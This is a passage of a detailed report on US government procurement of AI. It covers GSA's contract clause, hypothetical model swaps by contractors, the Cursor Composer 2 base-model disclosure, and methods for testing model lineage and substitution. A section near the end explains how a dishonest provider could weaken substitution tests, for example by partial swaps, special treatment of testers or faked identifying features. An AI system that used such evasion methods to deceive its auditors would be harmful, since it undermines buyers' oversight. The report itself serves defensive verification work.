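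The clause also has a self-deletion provision, under which it stays in the contract but has no effect in certain cases, such as when the contractor uses language models only in its internal systems. If a consultant put agency documents into a chatbot at its own office and sent the agency only the finished report, the clause would not apply unless the contracting officer had specified otherwise. The DeepSeek order could still apply, because the contract clause for such orders bars contractors from using a banned product to perform the work.

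The clause also does not apply when a product has language model features that the agency doesn't require or use and that process no government data. The building maintenance software that came with an unrequested chatbot might be exempt at first, but it probably wouldn't be after employees started asking the chatbot questions, and by then everyone may have forgotten that the clause is in the contract.

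The contractor will often be the first to judge whether the clause applies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted contracting officers to document, before adding the clause, that a language model would process government data. This requirement would have kept the clause out of some contracts, but it would also have made an official ask about the model. Because the clause is self-deleting, a reseller that doesn't know about the model may assume the clause has no effect.

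GSA closed one gap in its June draft, which had exempted models inside common commercial products such as word processors, as OMB's April memorandum does. The final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features if the language model is a material part of the product and handles government data.

### Three swaps in the benefits assistant

The clause would apply to the hypothetical benefits assistant because its main job is to summarize government files with a language model. The reseller is the prime contractor, and the vendor, gateway and host all handle the files. A 30-day notice requirement in the contract would cover any planned replacement of the model. Without that requirement, the agency would have to rely on the other terms.

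In the first case, the vendor switches to another American developer's model that is at least as accurate as the old one. The vendor does not have to give the seven-day notice, because nothing became worse, or the 72-hour notice, because nothing violated the clause. If a different developer's model counts as a successor, the vendor should still make reasonable efforts to let the agency try it before the switch.

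If the better model comes from a country on the agency's list, the switch breaks the agency's rule on origin but still does not trigger the seven-day notice. It triggers the 72-hour notice only if it also materially violates the GSA clause, for example because a foreign government controls the developer. The agency's list is a separate contract term, so an agency with such a list should require notice of violations of that term too.

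In the second case, the developer of the derived model rebuilds it on a base model from a listed country and publishes it under the same name. The developer never handles government data, so it doesn't have to tell anyone. The host downloads the new version and should help the agency try it before replacing the old one. But if the summaries are just as good and the host doesn't check the base model, nobody with a duty to report the breach knows about it.

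In the third swap, the host installs a worse model to save money and keeps the old label, without the reseller knowing. If the host knows the summaries have become worse, the terms that flow down to it require it to report the change within seven days. It would probably tell the gateway, its own customer, instead of the agency. If each of the four companies took its full seven days to pass the notice on, the agency would hear about the change on day 28.

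If the host doesn't disclose the swap, the reseller has nothing to report. The reseller may still be in breach of contract, but it can cite the host's attestation as evidence that it made its best efforts. The agency would have to discover the swap through the vendor's records, its own tests or employees' complaints about the summaries. A quarterly attestation would at least require the host to either admit the swap or lie about it every quarter.

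### Industry's objections and what they cost

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued for weaker duties because most contractors use or integrate other companies' models and can't control them. It told GSA that a prime contractor "will frequently have no knowledge of model changes unless the vendor publishes release notes". In making this argument, the Coalition also admitted that many sellers can't tell the government which model is in their product.

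The coalition added that large model providers offer fixed terms and don't sign attestations for individual customers. It proposed that contractors rely on published security certifications instead. Those would be easier to collect but, like FedRAMP's, would show little about a model's origin. Its better suggestion was that GSA negotiate terms with the leading model companies itself and publish a list of those that had agreed. GSA has far more bargaining power than a small reseller, and each company would have to answer only once. The list would be less useful for open-weight models, which many small hosts can run.

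The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) called the flow-down terms for open-weight developers unworkable and asked for a phased timetable. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia were also among the companies with major objections.

GSA responded mostly by revising the clause. The June draft required notice of "any known non-adherence", which the coalition said would include trivial paperwork errors. GSA limited the requirement to material violations. It also replaced the requirement that a model "must be truthful" with one for reasonable efforts, and limited flow-down to companies that handle government data, which excludes an open-weight developer that only publishes its model. A spokesperson told Will that GSA was trying to reduce duplicate compliance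 work and make the clause commercially workable.

GSA made only some of the changes industry wanted. The clause still overrides a contractor's commercial terms, but it can't change a reseller's private contract with a host. A reseller can therefore owe the government a notice that its supplier doesn't have to provide. GSA also allowed only three weeks between the announcement and the mandatory date for new contracts, with no phase-in. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

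The coalition repeatedly complains of burdens in its 25-page comment but doesn't put a dollar figure on them. A rough estimate is possible for the benefits assistant. If each of its four companies spends 10 hours a year on attestations and two hours on each of 12 change notices, the total is 136 hours, or about $13,000 a year at the $94.76 hourly rate from the Section 889 estimate. This excludes the cost of persuading a reluctant host to answer, which could be much larger.

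The June draft also made a contractor pay the costs of removing its model if the agency ended the contract because of an uncorrected violation of the unbiased principles. It left the cap on these costs blank for the contracting officer to fill in, so bidders could not judge the risk. The final clause sets the cap at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. The reseller owes the government this money even if the host made the swap and kept the savings, and can recover it from the host only if their private contract requires repayment.

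### The government's right to test

The final clause lets the government use its own questions in automated tests of the system "as deployed". Without this right, a vendor could offer a demonstration model that differs from the one employees use. The right would have helped the officials who bought the Federal Emergency Management Agency's disaster-planning tool.

Under the March draft, the contractor "must provide" the tools for these tests, while the final clause requires only best efforts. GSA also specified in March that it did not have to show contractors its test questions. Keeping them secret makes it harder for a company to tune a model to pass.

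The government can also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed a suspension to last only until the contractor had fixed the problem. An agency that suspects a swap can therefore stop sending files to the model before it has proof. Caseworkers would then have to write their own summaries, so an agency that depends heavily on the assistant may hesitate to suspend the model.

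By early December the clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks, which left little time for testing. Zava, writing in late November, described the government's right to test but no case of it doing so. Will's report on the final clause names no office, budget or software for the tests. Agencies may also lack the technical staff to run them, judging by what officials told GAO.

Simple tests would not cost much. If an official spent 10 minutes writing each of 500 questions, the set would cost about $7,900 at the same hourly rate. Grading the answers at two minutes each would cost about $1,600 per round, or $6,300 a year for quarterly tests. Money is easier to find than the expertise needed to choose questions that represent the agency's real work and to decide which wrong answers matter.

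An agency should run its first test on the day it accepts the product and keep the answers. Without that baseline, it might later find that 3% of summaries contain serious errors but could not tell whether the figure used to be 2%. If the contractor then said that nothing had become materially worse, the agency could not show otherwise.

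## Cursor's Composer 2: an undisclosed base model found by a user

A contractor could give an agency an accurate list of the models in its product but leave out the base model that one of them was built on, which the agency would need to know to apply a rule on origin. In March 2026, Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, similarly released a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A user noticed within about a day.

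Composer 2 isn't known to have broken any federal rule, but it would have broken the contract for the invented benefits assistant if China were one of the listed countries.

### How a user found Kimi

Cursor's March 19 launch post for Composer 2 described the model as "frontier-level" at coding and did not identify Kimi as its starting point, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). VentureBeat's launch coverage called Composer 2 a "Cursor-native release". But in the post, *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor credited the improvement to its "first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model on more text or code, so a careful reader could have asked which model Cursor had started with.

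A developer who posts as Fynn identified the base model by inspecting the requests that the Cursor app sent to its servers. VentureBeat reported that the requests contained a model identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The last two letters presumably stand for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Fynn's post, which said "At least rename the model ID," drew 2.6 million views.

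A Cursor vice president, Lee Robinson, confirmed the connection within hours. Cofounder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) on March 20. The statement said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a model hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership". At least three companies therefore knew about the base model before the launch, but none of them seems to have had a duty to tell Cursor's customers.

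VentureBeat questioned whether Cursor had at first met the attribution requirement in Moonshot's license for Kimi K2.5. The published license allows commercial use, but a product that earns more than $20 million a month must prominently display the model's name. Anysphere had announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue exceeded $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. The partnership through Fireworks may have had different terms, and Moonshot didn't complain. Such a requirement could help buyers, but they can't count on it, because only the licensor can enforce it, and the licensor may be content with payment or publicity.

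### A quarter of the compute

Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, gives the company's own share as 85% for the next version, Composer 2.5.

These figures show that Cursor did substantial work, but they would make a poor test of origin. A rule might treat a model as foreign if more than 20% of its compute came from a foreign base. Composer 2, at 25%, would then count as foreign and Composer 2.5, at 15%, would not, although both started from the same weights. A company could get any derived model under the limit by training it for longer.

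Compute is also only a rough measure of how much a model has changed. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating attempts at tasks rather than altering weights. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training that could adjust every weight, but the updates were so small that each step's changes compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". The full model has 1.04 trillion weights, or about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Many small steps can still add up to a large change, and the continued pretraining also changed the weights.

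### What a procurement office would have learned, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | What a buyer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| March 19 | Composer 2 launch | A new Cursor model, with no base named |
| March 19–20 | Fynn's post and the companies' replies | The base is Kimi K2.5, used through Fireworks |
| Late March | Technical report | Why Cursor chose Kimi and how it retrained it |
| May | Composer 2.5 launch | Same base, named in the announcement |
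| August 14 | SpaceX completes its purchase of Cursor | New owner, same base |
| November 30 | Cursor becomes Grok Build | New product name, same base |

An official who followed software developers on social media could have known by March 20 that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, but one who read only Cursor's own publications would have had to wait for the technical report. The report says Cursor picked Kimi K2.5 after comparing candidates on its own coding tests and on how efficiently they ran. In early April the text of the launch post still didn't mention Kimi, though it linked to the report.

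Cursor has been more open since then, naming Composer 2.5's base model from the start in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. But according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in an AI newsletter, the company has not disclosed the data it used for further training or which model generated Composer 2.5's practice tasks. An agency would need to know both if its rule on origin covered training on another model's outputs.

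The later entries in the table show that a supplier check can reveal little about a model's origin. Cursor (2026) announced that it now belonged to SpaceX, and Bonifacic (2026) reported the new name in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. An agency that looked up the supplier in December would find an American space company selling a product named after an American model, though the product page still listed Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5. That may change. Constantin (2026) noted in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor is training a larger model from scratch and may drop Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

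The wording of an agency's question would have mattered more than its timing. If an official had asked in March which model Cursor used and who supplied it, "Composer 2, from Anysphere" would have been a true answer. To learn about the base model, the official would have had to ask which model Cursor had trained Composer 2 from.

Some government software may have been built with Composer 2. A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton says that defense prime contractors use Cursor's tools to build software for the Pentagon. It doesn't say which models they use, and Cursor also sells access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter adds that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user is American. The November House report, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), cites a narrower finding, that some Chinese models wrote less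 secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics.

A contractor that wanted to avoid Kimi could have switched to another model in Cursor immediately, but probably at a higher price. The newsletter article reports average costs per coding task of $0.44 for Composer 2.5 in its fast mode and $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its most expensive setting, run in Anthropic's own coding tool. At those rates, a contractor with 100 programmers each running 10 tasks a day, 250 days a year, would pay about $925,000 more per year for Claude. Cheaper settings would narrow the gap, but the contractor would still have a financial reason not to ask about the base model.

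### If Cursor had renamed the label

The discovery took one day, by far the shortest time in any of these cases. Aventura's relabeled cameras went unnoticed for about twelve years. But Fynn found Kimi because someone had left its name in an identifier, which Cursor could have renamed with almost no effort. The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of inspection, and Fynn thought the lack of a block in Composer 2 was "probably an oversight". Cursor soon blocked it there too. Cursor doesn't seem to have named the base model of Composer 1.5, and no user seems to have proved what it was.

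Without the label, an outsider would have had only circumstantial evidence. The best evidence might have come from the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Developers usually keep a base model's tokenizer because replacing it means retraining the model to read different tokens. Kimi's tokenizer is public, so a customer who could see exact token counts could compare them with Kimi's on a few hundred unusual passages, such as rare names and Chinese poetry. A match on every passage would be hard to explain by chance.

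Even a perfect tokenizer match would not prove that Cursor had used Kimi's weights, since a company can adopt a public tokenizer for a model it trains from scratch. It also would not distinguish Kimi K2.5 from an earlier Kimi model with the same tokenizer. A footnote in Cursor's launch post said that Composer's tokens were about the same size as those of GPT models and that Anthropic's were about 15% smaller. That comparison gives only an average, which fits many models besides Kimi.

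Composer 2's writing habits, such as recurring phrases, typical answer layouts and subjects it avoids, would have been less reliable evidence of its base model. Cursor had rewarded it for particular styles of coding and communication during training, which would tend to erase habits inherited from Kimi.

An official who assumed that related models get similar test scores would have guessed that Composer 2 came from OpenAI. On CursorBench, Cursor's own set of programming tasks, Composer 2 scored 61.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 59.1 and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Kimi scored 73.0 by Moonshot's own measurement, but several unrelated models were about as close. Further training is meant to change what a model can do, so its scores may not resemble those of its base model.

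### Comparing the weights

A lineage test checks whether one model was derived from another. A tester who has both models' weights can compare them. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, and nothing later makes their individual weights line up. A derived model starts from its base model's weights, and further training usually leaves many traces of them.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order, since shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. If two models are unrelated, unit 17 in one should resemble unit 17 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit. The tester measures how well the models match in their original order, then shuffles one of them many times and measures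 again. If the models are unrelated, the chance that they match better in the original order than in all of 99 shuffled versions is 1 in 100. More shuffles can lower the false-alarm rate further, whatever data the developers trained on.

The researchers ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, and it identified every related pair, even when one model had received a lot of further training. A company that wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat the simplest version of the test by rearranging the model's units, so the researchers built a second test that first works out which units in the two models correspond. This test still worked when they retrained individual layers from scratch, but they support its false-alarm rate with experiments, not a proof.

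*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2025) focuses on heavily retrained models. Its method realigns two models' weight matrices and scores their similarity. The paper tests this on 60 pairs in which one model descended from the other and 90 unrelated pairs. The derived models had undergone changes including reinforcement learning, the removal of parts, and continued pretraining on up to 5.5 trillion tokens. The method classified all 150 pairs correctly.

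That is a strong result, but 90 correct results on unrelated pairs don't prove that the method never raises a false alarm. A test with a 3% false-alarm rate would still get all 90 right about 6% of the time. At that rate, an agency that screened 1,000 honest products against one banned base would wrongly flag about 30 of them. The agency should treat a match as a reason to demand training records before it cancels a contract.

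Composer 2 would probably have been an easy case for Zeng's weights test. Cursor kept Kimi's basic design, and although it did three times as much training as went into the base, Zeng's method still worked after very long retraining. The test can also distinguish a model built on Kimi's weights from one trained from scratch on Kimi's answers, which is often hard to do from outputs alone. The second model might write like Kimi, but it would have its own random starting point, so the test should find no match.

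The comparison requires access to the model's weights, but Cursor doesn't publish Composer's and offers the model only in its own product. An agency could write a contract that requires the vendor to let an independent laboratory run the comparison on the vendor's servers and take away only the score. The computing cost would be small. Zeng and colleagues' comparison took less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and even if a trillion-weight model took a thousand times as long, it would take about eight hours. Negotiating the access would probably cost far more. A dishonest vendor could also give the laboratory different weights from the ones that serve customers.

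### Comparing the outputs

A tester who can't access the weights can compare the models' answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave a suspected derived model and its suspected base the same prompts and counted how often they produced the same next token. Unrelated models also match fairly often, because most would complete "The capital of France is" in the same way. The researchers therefore measured how often the suspected derived model matched a group of unrelated models, and flagged it only if it matched the suspected base significantly more often.

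In a trial on more than 600 models, the test caught 80% to 90% of the derived models. Of the models it flagged, 5% to 10% were not derived. That share would rise if an agency used the test on products that rarely contained a banned base model.

It is hard to know how well this method would have worked on Composer 2. The largest models in the experiment had 4 billion weights, about 1/260 as many as Kimi K2.5. Heavy retraining also harms this method more than it harms a weights test, because retraining is meant to change a model's answers. Cursor's version would still have matched Kimi on many ordinary sentences, but so would other models trained on similar text.

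A product such as Cursor also makes testing harder, because it adds its own instructions and files to each prompt and shows the customer finished edits instead of individual next-token choices. A vendor could add more noise to the comparison by varying the answers. The tester also needs a candidate base model to compare against. Someone who had compared Composer 2 only with Claude and GPT would have learned that it came from neither, but not which model it did come from.

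All of these comparisons apply to a model at one moment, but Cursor has described using customers' interactions to improve Composer and releasing new versions of its weights several times a day. The weights in use by the afternoon would differ slightly from those tested in the morning. Such small updates hardly matter for tests of lineage, because they don't change which base a model came from, but they matter a great deal for tests that check whether a named model is the one answering.

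### An ingredients list for models

An agency could avoid most of this investigation by requiring the vendor to declare the base model. The vendor could do so in an AI bill of materials, a written inventory of the models, data and software in an AI product. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists an ordinary program's components so that customers can check whether any of them has a newly discovered flaw.

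Only a few fields would have revealed Kimi to a customer on March 19.

| Field | Honest entry for Composer 2 | Would it have revealed Kimi? |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and supplier | Composer 2, Anysphere | No |
| Base model and its developer | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI, China | Yes |
| License of each component | Moonshot's license for Kimi K2.5 | Yes, if the vendor listed the base as a component |
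| Hosting company | Fireworks AI | No, but the agency would know whom to ask |
| Digital fingerprint of the weights | A new value that matches no public model | No |

The base-model field has to list every earlier model that the product's model was built from. If another company had retrained Kimi first and Cursor had started from that company's version, an entry listing only the immediate parent could have shown an unfamiliar American name instead of Kimi.

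Older official guidance would not have guaranteed this entry. In 2021 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, set minimum contents for a software bill of materials, including each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies. A vendor could argue that a derived model no longer depends on its base, since it runs without the original file. CISA's 2025 draft update proposed adding licenses and digital fingerprints. These are useful for ordinary software, but retraining a model changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the base model's. CycloneDX, a widely used format for such lists, can already record which components another was derived from, so the main problem is not a missing technical format.

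OMB's December 2025 memorandum on AI lets agencies ask about changes made by a vendor other than the model's developer, but the question is optional. An honest answer about Composer 2 would have included Kimi. In November 2026, the House committees that questioned Cursor's maker were still recommending an AI bill of materials and a standard for tracing where models come from (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Their recommendations don't bind any agency or vendor.

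Companies can compile at least a rough inventory of the models they use when someone with authority asks. Bot Mutiny reported that DoorDash told the committees it had authorized and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash counted only uses that cost at least $5,000 in computing, which could leave out a small model with access to sensitive files. It also estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately. An inventory would let an agency identify the models that would take months to replace before it received a removal order.

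### Who checks the entries?

A bill of materials is another self-certification, because the vendor writes it, but it is still better than no statement at all. Cursor's launch post omitted Kimi without denying its use. A vendor that used a base model but entered "none" in the base-model field would have made a specific false statement and might be liable under the False Claims Act. An employee who knew the truth would also have a document to show investigators.

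VentureBeat argued that companies have an incentive to obscure a Chinese base model, since Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion depended partly on its reputation as a research company. Disclosure may do less harm than executives fear, since SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in April, the month after the disclosure. But SpaceX had no known rule against Chinese base models, and a vendor whose main customer has such a rule risks losing the contract.

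An agency could check an entry against other companies' records. In this case, Fireworks hosted the model, and Moonshot knew about the partnership and confirmed it publicly without any government request. This check would not work if a vendor downloaded the weights anonymously and ran them on its own servers, because the base model's developer might never learn of it.

A laboratory could check the entry directly with a weights test. If a vendor declares Kimi as its base, the laboratory needs only one comparison to confirm it. A claim that a model has no base is harder to verify, because the laboratory must compare the model with every plausible base. That is feasible for the few dozen open-weight models strong enough to build on, but the laboratory can't rule out a private model whose weights it doesn't have. If a buyer wants proof that Cursor trained its planned successor to Composer from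 scratch, the laboratory will need to do this second kind of check.

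## Tests that try to tell which model is answering

Even if Cursor let a laboratory compare Composer's weights with Kimi's, an agency would still have to trust that the same weights were answering its employees. A substitution test checks this as a black-box test, in which the tester sends questions to the live service and judges only the replies. GSA's AI clause gives agencies a right to test. The best recent method costs cents per service, but it has mostly worked on bare APIs, not on the finished products agencies buy.

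### What the tester is trying to show

Cai and colleagues set out the problem formally in April 2025. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply and picks one partly at random, so an honest service can answer the same question in two different ways. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the promised model gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for whatever is actually running. If the provider is honest, Q equals P for every prompt customers send. If the two differ for some prompts, the provider has substituted something.

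The tester has to estimate the difference from samples, and may flag an honest service or miss a real substitution. A test's false-alarm rate is the share of honest services it flags, and its power is the share of real substitutions it catches. Judging a test requires both numbers, because a test that flags nothing has no false alarms and one that flags everything has perfect power.

A provider may also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If it sends a share ρ of requests to a model with reply probabilities R, the customer receives replies from the mixture Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR. As ρ gets smaller, Q gets closer to P and the tester needs more samples to detect the substitution.

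### Why the obvious tests fail

The easiest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave their family name and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to give a false name, and this usually worked when the researchers tried it.

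Exam scores are no better at revealing compression. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and a compressed version scored 77.8%. Comparing replies word for word would instead flag almost every service. The researchers turned off random word choice and sent 100 questions to several API services. The replies never exactly matched those from their own copy of the same model, probably because the services used different chips and software.

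They also trained classifiers to recognize a model's writing style. Earlier research had reported about 98% accuracy in distinguishing different models and about 80% in distinguishing larger and smaller models in one series. On compressed copies, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

These failures matter less for a rule on origin than for one on accuracy. Compressing a model could break an accuracy rule, but it doesn't change who developed or supplied the model. Switching to another developer's model usually changes the writing style, which the classifiers were good at recognizing.

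A more careful method, model equality testing, takes a batch of replies from the service and another from a trusted copy. It measures how often two replies have the same token in the same position, both within each batch and between them. The tester then shuffles the replies between the two batches many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. When only 20% of the replies came from a compressed model, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

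Token probabilities give a stronger signal. Some APIs return the probability the model assigned to each token, and two copies of the same weights should produce nearly the same probabilities. But the tester needs a copy of the promised model, and the probabilities vary somewhat with chips and software. Of 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four returned no probabilities, two returned only the chosen token's, and five returned those of the top five or 20 candidates. Any provider can stop offering them. The researchers concluded that comparing probabilities was the best software method available, but not accurate enough to rely on.

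### Scoring how surprising each reply is

Honest providers serve the same model in different ways. One raises the temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, another discourages repeated words, and a third adds standing instructions to every prompt. These choices change Q but not the model. A test that allows for only one standard setup can therefore flag honest providers, but allowing for every setup may prevent the test from catching any dishonest ones.

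*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step test designed around this problem. The tester needs a copy of the promised model's weights but receives only text from the service.

1. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one reply to each.
2. The tester runs each reply through the trusted copy and measures how surprising that model finds it. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of one half scores 0.7 and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9. The tester adds up the reply's surprisal, subtracts the total expected from the promised model and divides by the standard deviation. If a reply totals 130 where the model would average 100, with a standard deviation of 10, its score is 3.
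3. The tester finds the one temperature at which the 200 scores add up as close to zero as possible. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the replies together, so this adjustment removes most of their effect. A reply from a different model tends to remain surprising at any temperature.
4. The tester counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are too many. To set the limit, the tester simulates honest services in 16 to 19 different setups and finds, for each one, a count that it exceeds no more than 5% of the time. The highest of these counts becomes the limit.

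In the experiments, the test allowed at most five to eight out-of-place replies out of 200. A provider that substitutes 10% of replies returns about 20 from the other model, so the test raises an alarm if roughly six to nine of those 20 look out of place.

### Which swaps the test catches

The researchers collected 143,955 replies from real APIs serving two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. They tested both short replies and longer ones of up to 400 tokens. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. On 26 endpoints with no unusual compression or added instructions, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.069. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, the probability of detecting the substitution was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings.

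| Promised model | Substitute | New developer? | Power, short replies | Power, longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | No | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | No | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | No | 0.73 | 1.00 |
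| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | No | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | No | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The test works best on the swaps that an origin rule is meant to prevent. It detected nearly every replacement of Google's model with a Chinese one, and even at 5% substitution its power against a model from a different developer was between 0.54 and 0.96. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the promised model, a swap that wouldn't break a rule on origin but could break one on behavior. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised power from 0.33 to 0.62 in one of the weak cases but didn't raise it in the weakest.

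The researchers only simulated the swaps, mixing a substitute's real replies with replies from their own copy of the promised model, so no provider was trying to fool them. They classified endpoints as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check of the endpoints' settings, without seeing the servers. The two promised models are also fairly small and public. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, only the developer and the companies it trusts have the copy the test requires.

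Mei and colleagues also ran adapted versions of two older tests, model equality testing and a 2025 method that ranks each API reply among 100 replies from a trusted copy. Once both allowed for the same range of honest setups, neither caught any 10% substitution in the main trials. An independent comparison would be more convincing, since the researchers were evaluating competitors to their own method. They list other recent approaches, including probe questions that identify a model and tests that detect changes over time.

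Model substitution happens in the commercial market. According to Mei and colleagues, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and a survey of API gateways (Lin and colleagues, 2026) documented deceptive model claims and opaque routing. Unusual setups are common even among providers that show no sign of dishonesty. In the API-TAIL study, 10 of the 37 endpoints used very heavily compressed weights, added their own instructions or ignored the customer's temperature setting.

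### Thirty-three alarms, about six of them real

A test this accurate can still produce mostly false alarms, because swapped models are probably rare. Suppose the government tests 400 products and eight of them contain a swapped model. With a power of 0.69, the test would catch about 5.5 of the eight on average. With a false-alarm rate of 0.069, it would also flag about 27 of the other 392, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

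The government could act only on products that fail two separate tests.

| Rule | Swaps caught | Swaps missed | Honest products flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 5.5 | 2.5 | 27 | 17% |
| Two alarms in two tests | 3.8 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 67% |

About two in three alarms would now be real, but the government would catch fewer than four of the eight swaps. The improvement also depends on the errors being independent, so that a false alarm on an honest product in March doesn't make another in April more likely. This is doubtful, because an honest product usually triggers an alarm for a lasting reason, such as an unusual setting. In the API-TAIL study, one provider that documented adding its own instructions failed 79% of the tests with short replies and 99% of those with longer ones. If 20 of the 392 honest products behaved like that provider on short replies,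 about 12 would fail both tests, and only about one double alarm in five would be real.

Both rates come from one study of plain endpoints. The false-alarm rate of 0.069 was the highest among 26 endpoints, most of which were below 0.005, and the power of 0.69 was the lowest among the 13 better settings. The median power across all 16 settings was 0.99. If the government's test had that power and a false-alarm rate of 0.005, it would catch nearly all eight swaps and flag about two honest products. The test could easily perform much worse on finished products than either calculation suggests.

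Each test cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, so the API charges for testing 400 products would be less than $64. Investigating the alarms would cost far more. If an official spent 40 hours on each of 33 alarms, at the $94.76 hourly rate from the Section 889 estimate, the total would be about $125,000.

After an alarm, it would be sensible for the agency to check evidence other than the replies. It could ask the vendor for the model and host names saved from its gateway, then ask the host which weights it had loaded. An odd temperature setting can cause a false alarm again when the same test is repeated, but it won't change a server's records. A dishonest host could still falsify those records.

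### Finished products are harder to test

API-TAIL measures how surprising a reply is given the exact prompt. When a caseworker asks the invented benefits assistant for a summary, the vendor's software adds hidden instructions and passages from the claimant's file and a policy manual. The agency sees only the button and the summary. A sentence about a housing allowance is more predictable when the claimant's file is in the prompt. A tester who runs the summary through a trusted copy of the model without the hidden text may therefore wrongly conclude that the vendor swapped the model.

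Routers can also cause false alarms. If the vendor has permission to send 10% of requests to a second approved model, the test may detect that model and wrongly suggest a breach. The tester would have to compare the replies with every approved model, which would be difficult if the router chooses from a long list.

Often the agency has no reference copy of the model either. It could collect replies from a closed model through the developer's API, but it could then only compare batches of text, the approach that did poorly against partial substitution. If the vendor made a derived model itself, it may be the only company with the weights.

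A contract could remove some of these obstacles by giving the agency direct access to the model, without the instructions and retrieved passages, so that the agency could test it like a plain API. But the vendor could connect that access to a different model from the one caseworkers use. A better contract would require the vendor to save the complete prompt and reply for a random sample of real requests. The agency could then run the test on those requests, using its own servers because the prompts would contain benefit files. The test would still depend on the vendor saving the prompts accurately.

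The agency could also repeat its acceptance-day test every month and compare the answers. This requires neither the hidden prompt nor a reference copy. A change in the answers doesn't show whether the vendor replaced the model or rewrote its instructions, but a large change that the vendor didn't announce is a good reason to question the vendor. This method can't detect that a product contained the wrong model from the beginning.

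### How a provider could weaken a test

Cai and colleagues describe three strategies for a dishonest provider. It can use a cheaper model for only some replies, give suspected testers the promised model while other customers get the cheaper one, or withhold information such as token probabilities. Mei and colleagues cite a 2026 paper showing that providers can also fake the features some tests use to identify a model.

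The best protection against special treatment is to make tests look like ordinary work. Well-known exam questions and questions about the model's name are easy to recognize. API-TAIL uses natural prompts and needs only one reply to each, so it doesn't raise suspicion by asking the same thing dozens of times. A sample of the agency's real requests would be even harder to recognize, because the provider wouldn't know which ones the agency would check later.

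Partial substitution also limits the provider's savings. If the substitute costs half as much to run, replacing 5% of replies saves only 2.5% of the provider's model costs. To save 25%, the provider has to replace half of its replies, which would make the swap much easier to detect. This argument doesn't apply to a provider with another motive. A host might use a banned model only as a backup during outages, which would save almost nothing but still break the agency's rule on origin.

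### A signed statement from the processor

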